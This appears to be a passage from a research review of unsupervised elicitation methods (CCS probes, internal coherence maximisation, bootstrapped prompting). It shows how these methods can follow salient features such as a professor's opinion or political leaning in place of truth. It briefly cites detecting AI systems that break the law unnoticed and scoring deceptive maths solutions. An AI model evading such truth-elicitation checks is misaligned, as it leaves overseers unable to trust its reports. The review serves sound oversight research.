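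The implied opinion avoids the repetition problem because Alice has not yet answered the final question. But a simple rule, giving the right topic unless it is "company", still reproduces her behaviour. She also recognises that the text is about a company and deliberately says something else, so she has no mistaken belief. The team also tried a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance with associated mistaken beliefs, and got mostly inaccurate and inconsistent probes.

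Later work has not fully answered this objection. Canavan and colleagues tested a character's agreement on mathematics problems, but their prompts also state whom the character agrees with. Sturgeon and colleagues found directions for historical figures' beliefs that don't rely on stated opinions, but they needed labels to find them.

### Film reviews as a stand-in for knowledge

In the film-review experiments, the sentiment of the review stands in for the truth, though it was the competing feature in the cause-and-effect questions that Schouten and Bloem examined. Sentiment is a property of the text that most readers can see, so a model can predict it correctly without knowing anything that people get wrong. The film-review experiments therefore show that one property of a text can displace another, but they don't show that a common misconception can displace what a model knows.

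The passage questions in BoolQ come closer to testing knowledge, and adding a random word gave a similar pattern there. However, Chinchilla's probes were not very accurate on these questions even without the added word, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Later tests by Canavan and colleagues answer the objection more fully, using mathematics problems and political statements whose accuracy is unrelated to their political side. The political statements and the cause-and-effect questions also partly answer the complaint about artificial features, because they already contain the competing feature.

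### Checks for new methods

Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts and second scores as sanity checks for future elicitation methods. A developer can add a feature unrelated to the answer, train the probe again, and measure how well it predicts that feature. As a further check, the developer can change the wording of the prompt in ways that should not matter.

Some of these tests work even when nobody knows the correct answers. The developer assigns the added feature at random and so knows its labels, and a probe that reproduces them has clearly found the wrong feature. If a small change in wording reverses many answers, at least one of the two sets of answers must contain many errors. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because it rules out only the features that someone thought to add. A method could be unaffected by both "Banana" and Alice's opinion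 and still reproduce a misconception that its developers share.

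## How prompting methods settle on one concept for a whole dataset

Prompting methods need only a model's predictions, unlike probes, which need its activations. They put some labelled items in the prompt and have the model predict the label of another. The first labels are random or come from the model itself. Language models are good at picking up what a list of labels has in common, so over many predictions the labels tend to converge on a single concept, which need not be correctness.

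### How internal coherence maximization scores labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Suppose a dataset D has items x₁ to x_N with provisional labels y₁ to y_N, each True or False. To score one label, ICM puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt, adds the item itself, and reads off the probability the model gives to its current label. The mutual predictability of the whole set is the sum of the logarithms:

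P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels)

Every logarithm is zero or negative, so a sum close to zero means the model could predict nearly every label from the others.

Labelling everything True also makes each label easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, I(D), which it counts with a simple rule that people supply. For mathematics problems, two different answers to the same problem can't both be True. For pairs of responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be True. The total score is

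U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where the weight α starts at 50 and may drop to 20 or 30 if the search is rejecting too many labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. The first is that honesty is more harmless than lying, the second is that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the other two reverse these claims. Labelling the first two True satisfies the rule, and the two labels fit together as judgments of harmlessness. Labelling them both False also satisfies the rule and is just as consistent, but it scores lower, only because the model associates "harmless" with honest behaviour. The wording therefore determines which group ICM labels True, a choice that CCS leaves open.

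### Searching and repairing contradictions

Scoring every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds up its labelled set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items with a logical link to a labelled one get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labelled items.
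4. Repair any contradictions that this creates.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. The number of starting labels is a compromise. With none, the model had too little context to understand the task and performed near chance. When Wen and colleagues started with a label on every item, the search often got trapped in a poor solution.

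ICM repairs a contradiction by trying every combination of labels that the rule allows for the two conflicting items and keeping the one with the highest total score. Wen and colleagues added this step because the penalty alone left many contradictions. The step can also let a correct new label overturn an earlier wrong one. But the score depends on how well a label fits the others. If most of the others follow an expert's opinion, the repair will usually favour whichever answer the expert supports.

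Step 3 reinforces a concept in the same way. Once the labels closely follow one concept, the model's most probable label for any item is the one that fits that concept, so revisiting the item doesn't change its label. Labels can be stable in this way whether they follow truth or political leaning.

### When the false labelling scores higher

An example with invented numbers shows how the score can be higher for the wrong concept. The dataset contains 50 political claims and their 50 negations. Negating a claim reverses both its truth and its political side, so labelling by either obeys the rule that a claim and its negation can't both be True. When the labels follow truth, the model infers each one from the others with probability 0.8, because some of the facts are obscure. When they follow political leaning, the probability is 0.9, because the wording reveals the political side.

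| Labelling of the 100 items | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 0.9 | −10.5 |
| Truth | 0.8 | −22.3 |
| Truth for half the claims, leaning for the rest | 0.65 | −43.1 |
| Coin toss for each claim | 0.5 | −69.3 |

Neither of the top two labellings contains a contradiction, so the penalty doesn't affect which one wins, and political leaning wins by 11.8. The gap grows by about 0.12 with every item, so a larger dataset would only widen it. If leaning is unrelated to truth in this dataset, the winning labels are right half the time. The mixed labelling scores badly because the model can't predict which concept applies to the next item.

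Farquhar and colleagues objected that many features satisfy logical consistency, and Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer. Mutual predictability improves on the CCS loss, which can't distinguish a coin toss from the truth, but it doesn't exclude a concept that the model can apply even more reliably than truth.

Even though the political labelling scores higher, ICM won't necessarily end up with it. The search compares small changes to the labels rather than the two complete labellings, so it could settle on truth if the early labels happened to fit truth better. But every step favours political leaning, because it is the easier pattern to continue.

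### How much the question in the prompt helps

An older experiment suggests that asking a base model whether a claim is true, as the prompt does, may favour truth less than one would hope. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. For instance, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. They then tested the models on items where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

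Both the base model and an instruction-trained version usually followed sentiment instead of features such as topic or length. On textual inference and questions about a passage, the base model tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained one followed the intended answer. Si and colleagues then added an instruction naming the intended feature. Averaged over all but the sentiment datasets, where the models already preferred the intended feature, the base model's agreement with it rose from 39.5% to only 41.1%. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words raised it to 51.4%. The instruction raised the instruction-trained model's agreement by 12.2 points.

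ICM names truth in the prompt by using the meaningful labels True and False. This doesn't ensure that a base model will assign the labels according to truth rather than another pattern in the examples, though current base models may follow instructions better than GPT-3 did.

### How bootstrapping can reinforce shared errors

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used bootstrapped few-shot prompting in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They first had the model label a random batch of items without examples, then used eight of these predictions, four True and four False, as examples for labelling a new batch. The new labels then served as examples in a longer prompt, which held up to 128 of them. Each label depends on earlier labels, so the procedure often increases mutual predictability even though it doesn't calculate an explicit score.

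On grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the model reached about 61% accuracy when prompted with randomly labelled examples and about 68% with correctly labelled ones. Bootstrapping took two rounds to close much of this gap. The model's first answers were often wrong, but they contained enough of the right pattern for the next round to improve on them.

The same feedback can amplify a wrong pattern. In another invented example, truth and political leaning are unrelated, so labels based on one differ from labels based on the other for half the statements. The model labels every statement correctly where the two match. Where they differ, its labels match political leaning 60% of the time in the first round and more often in each later round, because its own earlier labels make that pattern clearer.

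| Round | Disagreements labelled by leaning | Labels that are correct | Labels that match leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

If the first round had been 70% correct with its errors scattered at random, only half the labels would have matched political leaning. Truth would then have been the best explanation of the labels, and the next round could have been more accurate. So the accuracy of the first round matters less than whether its errors share a pattern the model can recognise.

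Longer prompts can make a small lead decisive. Among 128 examples from the first round in the table, about 102 labels would match political leaning and about 90 would match truth. An ideal reasoner with no initial preference, assuming that 10% of the labels were wrong at random, would judge political leaning over 200 billion times more likely than truth to be the rule. Real models don't reason this exactly, but Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapping also lost accuracy when a dataset contained a strong competing feature.

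### What ICM achieved

ICM performed nearly as well as training on correct labels on the standard benchmarks. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other tasks. The Alpaca benchmark is a dataset of paired chatbot responses to rank by helpfulness and harmlessness, not the model of the same name.

| Task | ICM | Training on labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
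| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgment per item) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

In the last task, the model picks which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators had an estimated accuracy of 60%, so ICM recovered an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. This is the best evidence that ICM can work beyond human ability, although no other concept obviously competes with the author's gender in those pairs.

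The TruthfulQA result bears more directly on false beliefs. If ICM had settled on "what many people believe", it would have scored badly. But the misconceptions in that benchmark are well known, and many texts debunk them. Labelling by "what a fact-checking article would say" would score just as well as labelling by truth, so the score is not evidence for one over the other.

Wen and colleagues also prompted models with examples whose labels were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. The models did substantially worse than with ICM's labels. ICM's errors are evidently not random, and Wen and colleagues suspect that its labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. On these benchmarks, that understanding was close to correct. On tasks where it is not, a model would learn errors that follow a pattern more easily than random ones.

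ICM was also robust to bad starting labels. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, and random starting labels did about as well on average as correct ones. The search mostly replaces its starting labels with ones that fit whatever concept the model favours. This helps when that concept is truth, but it also suggests that a few correct starting labels wouldn't lead the search to truth if the model favoured something else.

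The largest test produced a chat assistant from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The team labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a faster variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on the labels instead of putting them all in a prompt. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the assistant to get high scores. They evaluated the assistant with a reward model for Claude 4 Opus. On average, it matched an assistant trained from production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had earlier reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that an assistant based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed one trained with human supervision.

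This shows that ICM can produce a useful assistant without human labels, but the judge was itself a reward model. If both reward models gave higher scores to some feature such as polish, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. In a direct test of accuracy, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels did worse on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was clearest on two hard test sets, where the model trained on human labels reached 66% and most other reward models were near chance.

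### Moral judgments and shared opinion

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels matched the benchmark's at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, agreement was lowest for comparisons of how pleasant two situations are, at 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for the 70B model.

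Both benchmarks take their labels from crowdsourced human judgments, and Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants thought. High agreement with these labels therefore shows that ICM can recover widely shared moral opinion, but not whether it would give the correct moral judgment when the popular one is wrong.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested statements that various groups have, or should have, certain human rights. ICM failed to affirm 4.1% of them, compared with 12.0% for the base models under ordinary prompting. But affirming every statement would earn a perfect score, and giving every item the same label is the shortcut that mutual predictability rewards. The lower error rate may therefore be weak evidence of what the models represent about human rights.

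### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that one always counted as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than guessing, and Wen and colleagues concluded that the method can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model.

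This failure has a different cause from the one in the political example. A model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing connects it to the quality of a poem, and no method could infer a preference that nobody has stated. Even if two poems differed only in whether they mentioned the sun, nothing would lead ICM to choose the one that did. A single sentence of instructions might solve the problem.

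In the political example, the prompt specifies the wanted concept, truth, and the model represents it, but labeling by political side makes the labels more predictable. ICM would probably find truth if the statements' wording stopped revealing their political side. Accuracy is near 50% in both this example and the poem test, so accuracy alone doesn't show which failure has occurred. The poem test shows that ICM needs the wanted concept to be salient, but not what happens when another concept is more salient.

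### Simpler methods, a leak and a failed replication

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM produce its results. They measured how much each simple method closed the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Combining bootstrapping with the logical rules closed 83–100%. Fine-tuning models on the labels from this combination closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

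Random labels contain no information about which answers are right. If they close most of the gap, the model mainly lacked a clear idea of the task's format, and it favoured the intended concept once it had seen a few examples. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. Matching the supervised ceiling on such datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can choose truth over a strong competing concept. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that these techniques may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

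They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked the correct labels. Wen and colleagues state the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but their scheme forced answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if their correct labels matched, and opposite predicted labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong, so the scheme labels them all True or all False. A model that is sure Rome is wrong will then also label Saint Petersburg correctly, without having to judge it separately.

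Because of the leak, ICM's score on TruthfulQA was not fully unsupervised. It is unclear how much the leak helped, but it probably doesn't account for most of the result, since Wen and colleagues reported that accuracy fell only moderately when they removed the logical rule altogether.

Shrivastava and colleagues then tried to reproduce ICM with its official code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 items. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Knowing when to stop the search would require labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, an ICM coauthor had independently replicated the paper's findings with separate code and a different base model, so the method can evidently work, but not reliably.

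Computing time is a further obstacle, because every change to the labelled set requires a new prediction for each item already in it. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping with 128 examples labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

The good results also depended on small training sets. With about 30,000 items instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that training on a large labelled set teaches the model something new, which elicitation by definition can't do.

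Shrivastava and colleagues also trained a probe by searching for labels that other probes could predict, much as ICM does with prompts, and it performed about as well as CCS. They think mutual predictability in a probe is another way of preferring widely separated groups, like the confidence term of CCS. If so, prompting and probing methods have a similar weakness, since both favour whichever concept divides the data most cleanly.

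### Coherence as a form of regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Bootstrapping approximately samples answers according to their coherence. ICM optimises a closely related quantity, in which each label depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

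In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Among the rest, half choose mustard for burgers and half choose ketchup for fries, and the two choices are independent. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are therefore each chosen by 35% of people, more than the 30% who choose mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, while mustard with ketchup has only 0.175. The most coherent set of answers is mayonnaise twice, although it isn't the most probable answer to either question.

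Choosing answers that fit together can correct individual mistakes, because it can rule out a likely answer that doesn't fit with the others. But for the same reason, it can select a minority doctrine whose claims nearly always appear together over correct answers that appear more often but separately.

The theory treats coherence as regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that what a learner finds on some examples carries over to others. A set of answers with coherence χ takes about B = −χ bits to describe, using the model as the code. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any such set on N randomly chosen labelled questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

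√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits and 21 points for answers that take 40 bits, so more coherent answers have a better guarantee. With no labelled questions, N is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for that case, in which the model's pretraining data take the place of labelled examples.

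A second theorem shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring coherence with the model that most closely approximates the distribution that generates the answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available. They stress that the theorem concerns a lower bound and doesn't show that coherence beats other kinds of regularisation in practice.

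The more important assumption for elicitation is the theorem's definition of accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from that same distribution. If the distribution reflects what people write, accuracy here means agreement with human text. On a question where most texts repeat the same mistake, a better approximation would make the mistaken answer more coherent.

Qiu and colleagues consider whether their method could converge on a "coherent-but-false" set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such beliefs start with low coherence because they contradict the pretraining data, but they leave open whether the data determine a single best set of beliefs. Their reply is reasonable for fringe theories but much weaker for widespread misconceptions. In Krestnikov's models, correct answers had no advantage over a single systematic false rule, even when the two were equally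 common.

Their experiments show that coherence can expose falsehood in some settings. They asked GPT-5 for both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to hard mathematics problems. A small model (0.6 billion parameters) gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. When it scored solutions to related problems together, the honest ones fitted one another better. The deceptive solutions did not have to share a single false theory, though, and errors that did share one would be a harder test.

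In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues optimised the coherence of a small Llama model's answers to mathematics problems over 40 rounds. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the last round. Accuracy at each run's best round, usually near the middle of the run, averaged 45.9%. Picking the best of 40 rounds exaggerates the peak, but they also saw runs collapse onto a narrow set of coherent answers with low accuracy. They recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to check the answers.

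## Later tests: an expert's opinion, political leaning and toxicity

Farquhar and colleagues tested only probes, and mostly with features that no real dataset would contain. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested both probes and prompting methods on more realistic data. They added competing features to mathematics problems, and also used political statements and news-site comments that already contained such features.

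### Methods and scores

For these tests they used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer at once, without written reasoning.

| Method | What it relies on | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | The question alone | Baseline |
| Few-shot prompting, random labels | Examples with meaningless labels | Baseline |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | The model's own earlier answers | Unsupervised method |
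| Few-shot prompting, correct labels | Examples with correct labels | Ceiling |
| Random probe | A random direction | Baseline |
| CCS | Consistent and confident pairs | Unsupervised method |
| First principal component | The largest variation among the differences | Unsupervised method |
| Supervised probe | Correct labels for the task | Ceiling |

The later tests also included probes trained on easy labelled questions, as well as several ensembles of probes. Every method gives each item a single truth score. For prompting, the score is the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one. For a probe, it is the difference between the positions of the two paired activations along the probe's direction.

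Canavan and colleagues made two choices using labels that a real user would not have. They chose the sign of each unsupervised probe by AUROC, and they read all activations from the layer where CCS did best on plain mathematics problems. The choice of layer helps CCS on mathematics but could have hurt the probes on the other datasets, because the best layer for checking arithmetic may be a poor one for political facts.

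### A professor's answer, punctuation and tense

Each GSM8K question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models. The prompt showed the two solutions and then the claim "Response 1 more correct than Response 2", which the model had to label True or False.

Canavan and colleagues made three modified versions, each with one added feature. In the first, the prompt says "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and gives the number from one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the professor is right half the time. In the second, one solution at random has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In the third, one solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

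| Added feature | Accuracy of most methods, compared with plain GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Professor's agreement | More than 10 percentage points lower |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Changed tense | Within 2 points |

These comparisons hold the model's knowledge fixed, because the problems are the same with and without the professor.

A 10-point drop can occur when a method follows the professor's opinion instead of correctness on only some of the problems. A method that always followed the professor would score 50%. Suppose a method scores 75% on the plain problems and, with the professor added, follows the professor on a share s of the problems and works as before on the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.75(1 − s) + 0.5s, so a 10-point drop means that s is 0.4.

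The drop in accuracy could mean that the methods follow the professor's opinion, or only that the extra sentence made them less reliable. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, and Canavan and colleagues report only accuracy on the correct answer for this dataset. Farquhar and colleagues scored each probe against both the correct answer and Alice's opinion.

A probe could also detect the professor's agreement by matching numbers, without representing anyone's opinion. This is harder than matching the last word in the Alice experiment, because the model has to find which solution contains the professor's number and then relate that to a claim about Response 1. It is still much easier than solving the problem.

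In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school problem is good evidence of the correct answer, and a model can't tell from a single prompt that this professor is right only half the time. A model that predicts text should therefore lean towards the professor's answer. Exclamation marks and verb tenses provide no such evidence, so the order of the three features may partly reflect how relevant each one seems to correctness.

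### Asking for facts and getting politics

LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. According to *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), it contains 12,836 claims, each with one of six ratings from "pants on fire" to true. Canavan and colleagues used two uncorrelated labels, one for whether a statement is factually correct and one for its political side. Only the wording of the prompt indicates which label the model should predict. They did the same with Civil Comments, a set of comments from a news site.

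| Dataset | Wanted label | Claim in the prompt | Competing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Factual correctness | "The given political statement is factually correct." | Political leaning |
| LIAR | Political leaning | "The given statement is politically left-wing." | Factual correctness |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | "This comment is sexually explicit." | Toxicity |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | "This comment is toxic." | Sexual explicitness |

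Each of these prompts clearly specifies the concept to elicit. With the prompt about political leaning, all methods matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. With the prompt about correctness, all methods except ensembles of principal-component probes still matched the political labels better.

Only the statements on which the two labels differ affect this comparison, because where the labels agree, a method matches both or neither. A method that matches political leaning better than fact overall must therefore have matched political leaning on more than half of the statements where the two conflict.

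If this finding includes zero-shot prompting, as the wording suggests, the search for consistent labels can't be the whole cause, because zero-shot prompting involves no such search. The model's ordinary answers to a question about correctness would already have followed political leaning, and bootstrapping would have started from those answers.

### Toxicity and sexual explicitness

On Civil Comments, labels tended to match toxicity better than sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about explicitness, bootstrapping was the only unsupervised or easy-to-hard method whose labels clearly matched explicitness better than toxicity. The other methods' labels matched toxicity about as well or better.

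The method matched both labels equally well, which means that the prompt gave the intended concept no advantage. When a comment was toxic but not explicit, or explicit but not toxic, the method agreed with each label about half the time. This holds even if the two labels are correlated across the dataset.

Bootstrapping may have avoided this failure because explicit language is easy to recognise. If most of the model's first answers were right, they would have made good examples for the next round. On LIAR, the first answers probably tracked political leaning more closely than truth, and bootstrapping would have strengthened that pattern. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

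Both properties are visible in the comment itself, so even a small model should be able to judge them. Civil Comments is therefore better evidence than LIAR that one feature can displace another that the model also represents. But neither label concerns a fact about the world, so the result doesn't show a false belief displacing a true one.

### Mathematics mixed with political opinion

In another test, Canavan and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions on questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between.

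They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let G be the scores on mathematics, P the scores on political opinions, and μ the average of each group. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the total variance of the scores when half the items come from each source. Invented scores show how the measure behaves.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect solutions | Liberal and conservative opinions | Relative confidence |
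|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about opinions | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 100% |
| Liberal opinions marked as correct | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 50% |
| Items sorted by source | −0.9, −1.1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.5% |

In all three patterns, every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one, so the AUROC on mathematics is perfect. A user who checked only the mathematics would see no difference between the patterns.

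No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Bootstrapping came close to the second pattern. It ranked mathematical solutions well, but Canavan and colleagues report that it converged on marking all politically liberal answers as correct. CCS produced something like the third pattern, separating mathematics from politics instead of truth from falsehood. A supervised probe avoided both problems when its training labels included a target of 0.5 for every opinion.

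The source of an item is the same in both texts of a contrast pair, but it can remain after normalisation in the same way as "Banana" and "Shed" did. In this case, nobody added a word to create the difference.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different sources is unrealistic. A less extreme mixture could still occur in practice, for example when a company pools questions from several departments to get a larger training set.

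### Shell commands and sequence length

Canavan and colleagues also tested sequences of ten computer commands, some safe and others ending with the computer running malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Performance was already low with a balanced set, which the researchers attribute to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so sorting by length would barely separate them. The researchers did not test this explanation by varying length separately.

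The dataset also contains a feature that could raise scores for the wrong reason. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A method that recognised these commands but did not judge danger would correctly rank 58% of the pairs of safe and malicious sequences and tie on the other 42%. Its AUROC would be 0.58 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.79, which is better than 0.75.

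### Whether the model knew the political facts

If Llama 3.1 8B has no information about whether the statements in LIAR are correct, no method could have elicited the answer, and there was no truth feature for political leaning to displace. The supervised probe is meant to check for this. If it scores near chance, the facts were not linearly readable at that layer. If it scores well, the layer contained some information about the ratings that the unsupervised methods failed to find.

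Other work on the same kind of statement suggests that the model had little ability to tell which statements were true. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) had several Llama models sort 17,856 PolitiFact claims into two classes without looking up evidence. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, was correct on 54.3%, while calling every claim true would have scored 52.7%. The paper's results table also gives this model an F1 score of 64.9%, but the averaging method used should make F1 equal to accuracy, so the model's exact accuracy is doubtful. Llama 3.1 70B was correct on 68.4%, and its F1 score is nearly the same.

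Even a high supervised ceiling would not prove that Llama had learned the facts. Sahitaj and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 395 million parameters, on the text of the claims and their ratings. It reached 66.6% on two classes. A model of that size is unlikely to have stored many facts about American politics, so it probably relied on topics and wording that tend to go with false claims. A supervised probe on Llama could use the same cues.

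The statements are hard for larger models too. According to *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025), the original 2017 work on LIAR reached 27.4% accuracy on the six ratings, when guessing would give about 17%. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Without web search, the standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. They cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 came close to 70% when the ratings were reduced to true and false.

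So the LIAR result may have arisen because the model represented correctness less strongly than politics, or because it hardly represented correctness at all. Running the same test on Llama 3.1 70B, which Canavan and colleagues already used for the mixed dataset, would help distinguish these explanations. They could also restrict the test to statements that the model judges correctly when the wording is politically neutral.

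The outcome is bad for someone using the method under either explanation. A model that lacks the answer should give uncertain scores. If it sorts the statements by political side instead, the user gets orderly labels that look like knowledge.

### Salience as an explanation

Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that salience explains all these results, with the professor's opinion more salient than punctuation or tense, political leaning more salient than factual correctness, and toxicity more salient than sexual explicitness. But they infer salience from the results it is meant to explain. The poem test of internal coherence maximization has the same problem, because the method's failure was the reason for saying that a liking for poems about the sun wasn't salient.

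The hypothesis still has some content, because most methods were affected in the same order. Prompting uses the model's answers while probes read its activations, so each could have had its own weaknesses. The shared order suggests a common cause in the model, but that cause could be how useful the professor's opinion is as evidence rather than how strongly the model represents it.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) provides separate evidence on political leaning. Tam trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A probe at layer 18 of 32 separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time, partly because many tweets have no political content.

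That shows that a probe trained with labels can predict party from the activations, but not that party stands out without labels. The line between the average Republican activation and the average Democratic one gave an AUROC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents party along several dimensions. The gap could also arise with a single dimension if the activations vary a lot along that line for unrelated reasons, because training a probe can find a direction less affected by such variation. Either way, party does not seem to dominate the activations for a single tweet. It might still dominate the differences within contrast pairs, where much of the unrelated variation cancels out.

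The random probe could provide a rough measure of salience without any search, because a random direction picks up each feature, on average, in proportion to how far that feature separates the paired activations. If random probes match political leaning better than correctness, political leaning must separate the activations more at that layer. All methods except some ensembles reportedly matched political leaning. This seems to include the random probe, which would support the salience explanation for LIAR.

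A proper test would make a prediction before running the search:

1. Use labels to find a direction for the truth and one for the competing feature.
2. Measure how much the differences within contrast pairs vary along each direction.
3. Predict which feature an unsupervised method will return on new data, then run it.

A correct prediction would be almost guaranteed for the principal-component method, since that method looks for variance. It would be more informative for CCS and most informative for prompting. Canavan and colleagues did not report such a test. They could also vary the strength of one feature and check whether the measured variance and the loss of accuracy rise together. For example, they could have the professor repeat the answer or replace the professor with a stranger.

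### Methods and conditions left untested

Canavan and colleagues tested no method that fine-tunes the model on its labels, although much of the success of internal coherence maximization came from fine-tuning. They did not test internal coherence maximization itself either, and instead used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and had similar accuracy on earlier benchmarks. They also left out weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one. They note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those of the unsupervised techniques they did test.

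Written reasoning could change the results most on mathematics, because a model that works through a problem before answering can check the professor's number. Reasoning may help less on political statements, where the difficulty is often a lack of information. DeVerna and colleagues found that reasoning did little to improve their models' fact-checking.

All the tests with competing features used one small model from 2024. Larger models store more facts, but they may also represent expert opinion and political leaning more strongly, so the effect of size is hard to predict. No replication or published reply appears to exist as of December 2026. *The Truth Was Never Gone (2026)* supports the general point that a truth probe can fail while the truth remains linearly readable, but it studied a different setting.

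### How the failure could go unnoticed

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using these methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could supply correct labels for such cases. Developers would probably test the method on GSM8K or a similar benchmark, where it works well, and then apply it to cases they can't check.

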